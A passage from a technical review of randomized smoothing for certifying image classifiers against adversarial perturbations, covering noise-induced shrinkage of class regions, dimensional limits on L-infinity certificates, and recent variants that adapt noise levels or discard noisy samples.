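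Mohapatra and colleagues trace the imbalance to shrinking class regions. They prove that a bounded region shrinks under enough smoothing and eventually disappears. The effect is severe in high dimensions. With two classes and σ = 0.25, a ball-shaped region in the space of CIFAR-10 images disappears if its radius is below about 13.9, because more than half of the noisy copies of even its central image fall outside it.

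Training on noise does not necessarily prevent the shrinkage. The training loss is an average of separate scores for each noisy copy, whereas the vote combines the predictions on all the copies into a single answer that is right or wrong. The network with the lowest training loss may therefore not have the most accurate vote.

Gao and colleagues found that noise can also lower accuracy by limiting what a network can learn. They proved that above a critical noise level, a model can no longer fit some labellings of the training set that it could fit without noise. This gives the model less freedom to overfit, which narrows the gap between training and test accuracy, but it can also rule out the correct labelling. Experiments with random labels were consistent with the theory. More noise narrowed the gap but considerably reduced both clean and adversarial accuracy.

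Gao and colleagues also attacked their networks. Training with noise gave some robustness even without the vote, but the vote was ineffective on networks trained without noise. The robustness from training alone is consistent with the modest gains in the earlier trials, but it was measured only against attacks and is not guaranteed.

### Limits against L-infinity attacks

Smoothing gives weak guarantees against the L-infinity attacks that most of the earlier trials used. An attack of 8/255 on every value of a CIFAR-10 image has an L2 norm of 1.74. Cohen and colleagues certified at most 14% of images with any network at a radius of 1.5, so the share at 1.74 cannot be higher. For an L-infinity limit of 2/255, the L2 norm is only 0.43, and their networks certified at least 43% of images at that radius.

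Two papers from February 2020 suggest that a different noise distribution would not solve this problem. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ_∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, proved that any noise that certifies an L-infinity radius ε for every base classifier must have a variance that grows at least in proportion to dε² in 99% of pixels, so the noise overwhelms the image as the dimension d grows. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) showed that noise drawn independently for each pixel has essentially the same dependence on dimension as Gaussian noise, whatever its distribution.

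Yang and colleagues proved the broadest limit. If a method uses only the vote shares, and the noise leaves distant inputs distinguishable, its certified L-infinity radius must shrink at least as fast as 1/√d as the input dimension d grows. Gaussian noise achieves this rate, up to a constant. Uniform noise from a cube is worse, with a radius that shrinks like 1/d, even though the cube is itself an L-infinity ball.

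Higher image resolution partly offsets the effect. Cohen and colleagues showed that if an image has twice as many pixels along each side, a classifier can average each block of four pixels and tolerate twice the noise, which doubles the certified L2 radius. But √d also doubles, so the L-infinity radius stays the same.

A method could get past Yang and colleagues' limit by using information about the base network beyond its vote shares. They mention one that was about 100 times slower than ordinary certification.

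### Noise choice in 2025 and 2026

Gaussian noise remains the usual choice for images, and *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) presents it as the standard example. Recent work has changed the amount of noise added to each image or pixel more than it has changed the noise distribution.

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) chooses a noise level σ for each image. This is risky because an attacker's changes to the image might also change σ. The paper proves that the certificate stays valid if σ is constant throughout the certified region. The method performed well at both small and large radii, whereas no single σ did in Cohen and colleagues' results.

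*Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) varies the noise from pixel to pixel. It starts from the certificates for ordinary smoothing, where every pixel receives noise of the same strength and the certified radius depends on the noise distribution and the norm of the attack.

Lin and colleagues tried to remove the need for both noise in training and thousands of noisy copies. Their method treats most of the network as linear around the clean image and estimates the vote from that approximation. They report higher certified accuracy than ordinary smoothing with nearly a tenth of the computation. However, the guarantee is weaker, because the approximation assumes small noise and the confidence bound covers only errors from sampling the approximate vote, not the gap between that vote and the real one.

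Discarding some of the noisy copies can also make the certificate invalid. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, consider a system that keeps only one copy in ten. If 90% of the remaining copies agree, the winning class accounts for only 9% of all copies, and an attacker who moves the image can change the share of copies kept. In one of their examples, the ordinary formula gives a radius of 0.19 at a point only 0.1 from the boundary.

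The Gaussian certificate provably still holds if the system keeps only the noisy copies that fall within a convex set, or if it alters copies after drawing them but discards none. Clipping noisy pixels to the range from 0 to 1 therefore preserves the certificate. Redrawing any pixel that falls outside that range also preserves it, because the set of valid images is a cube, which is convex.
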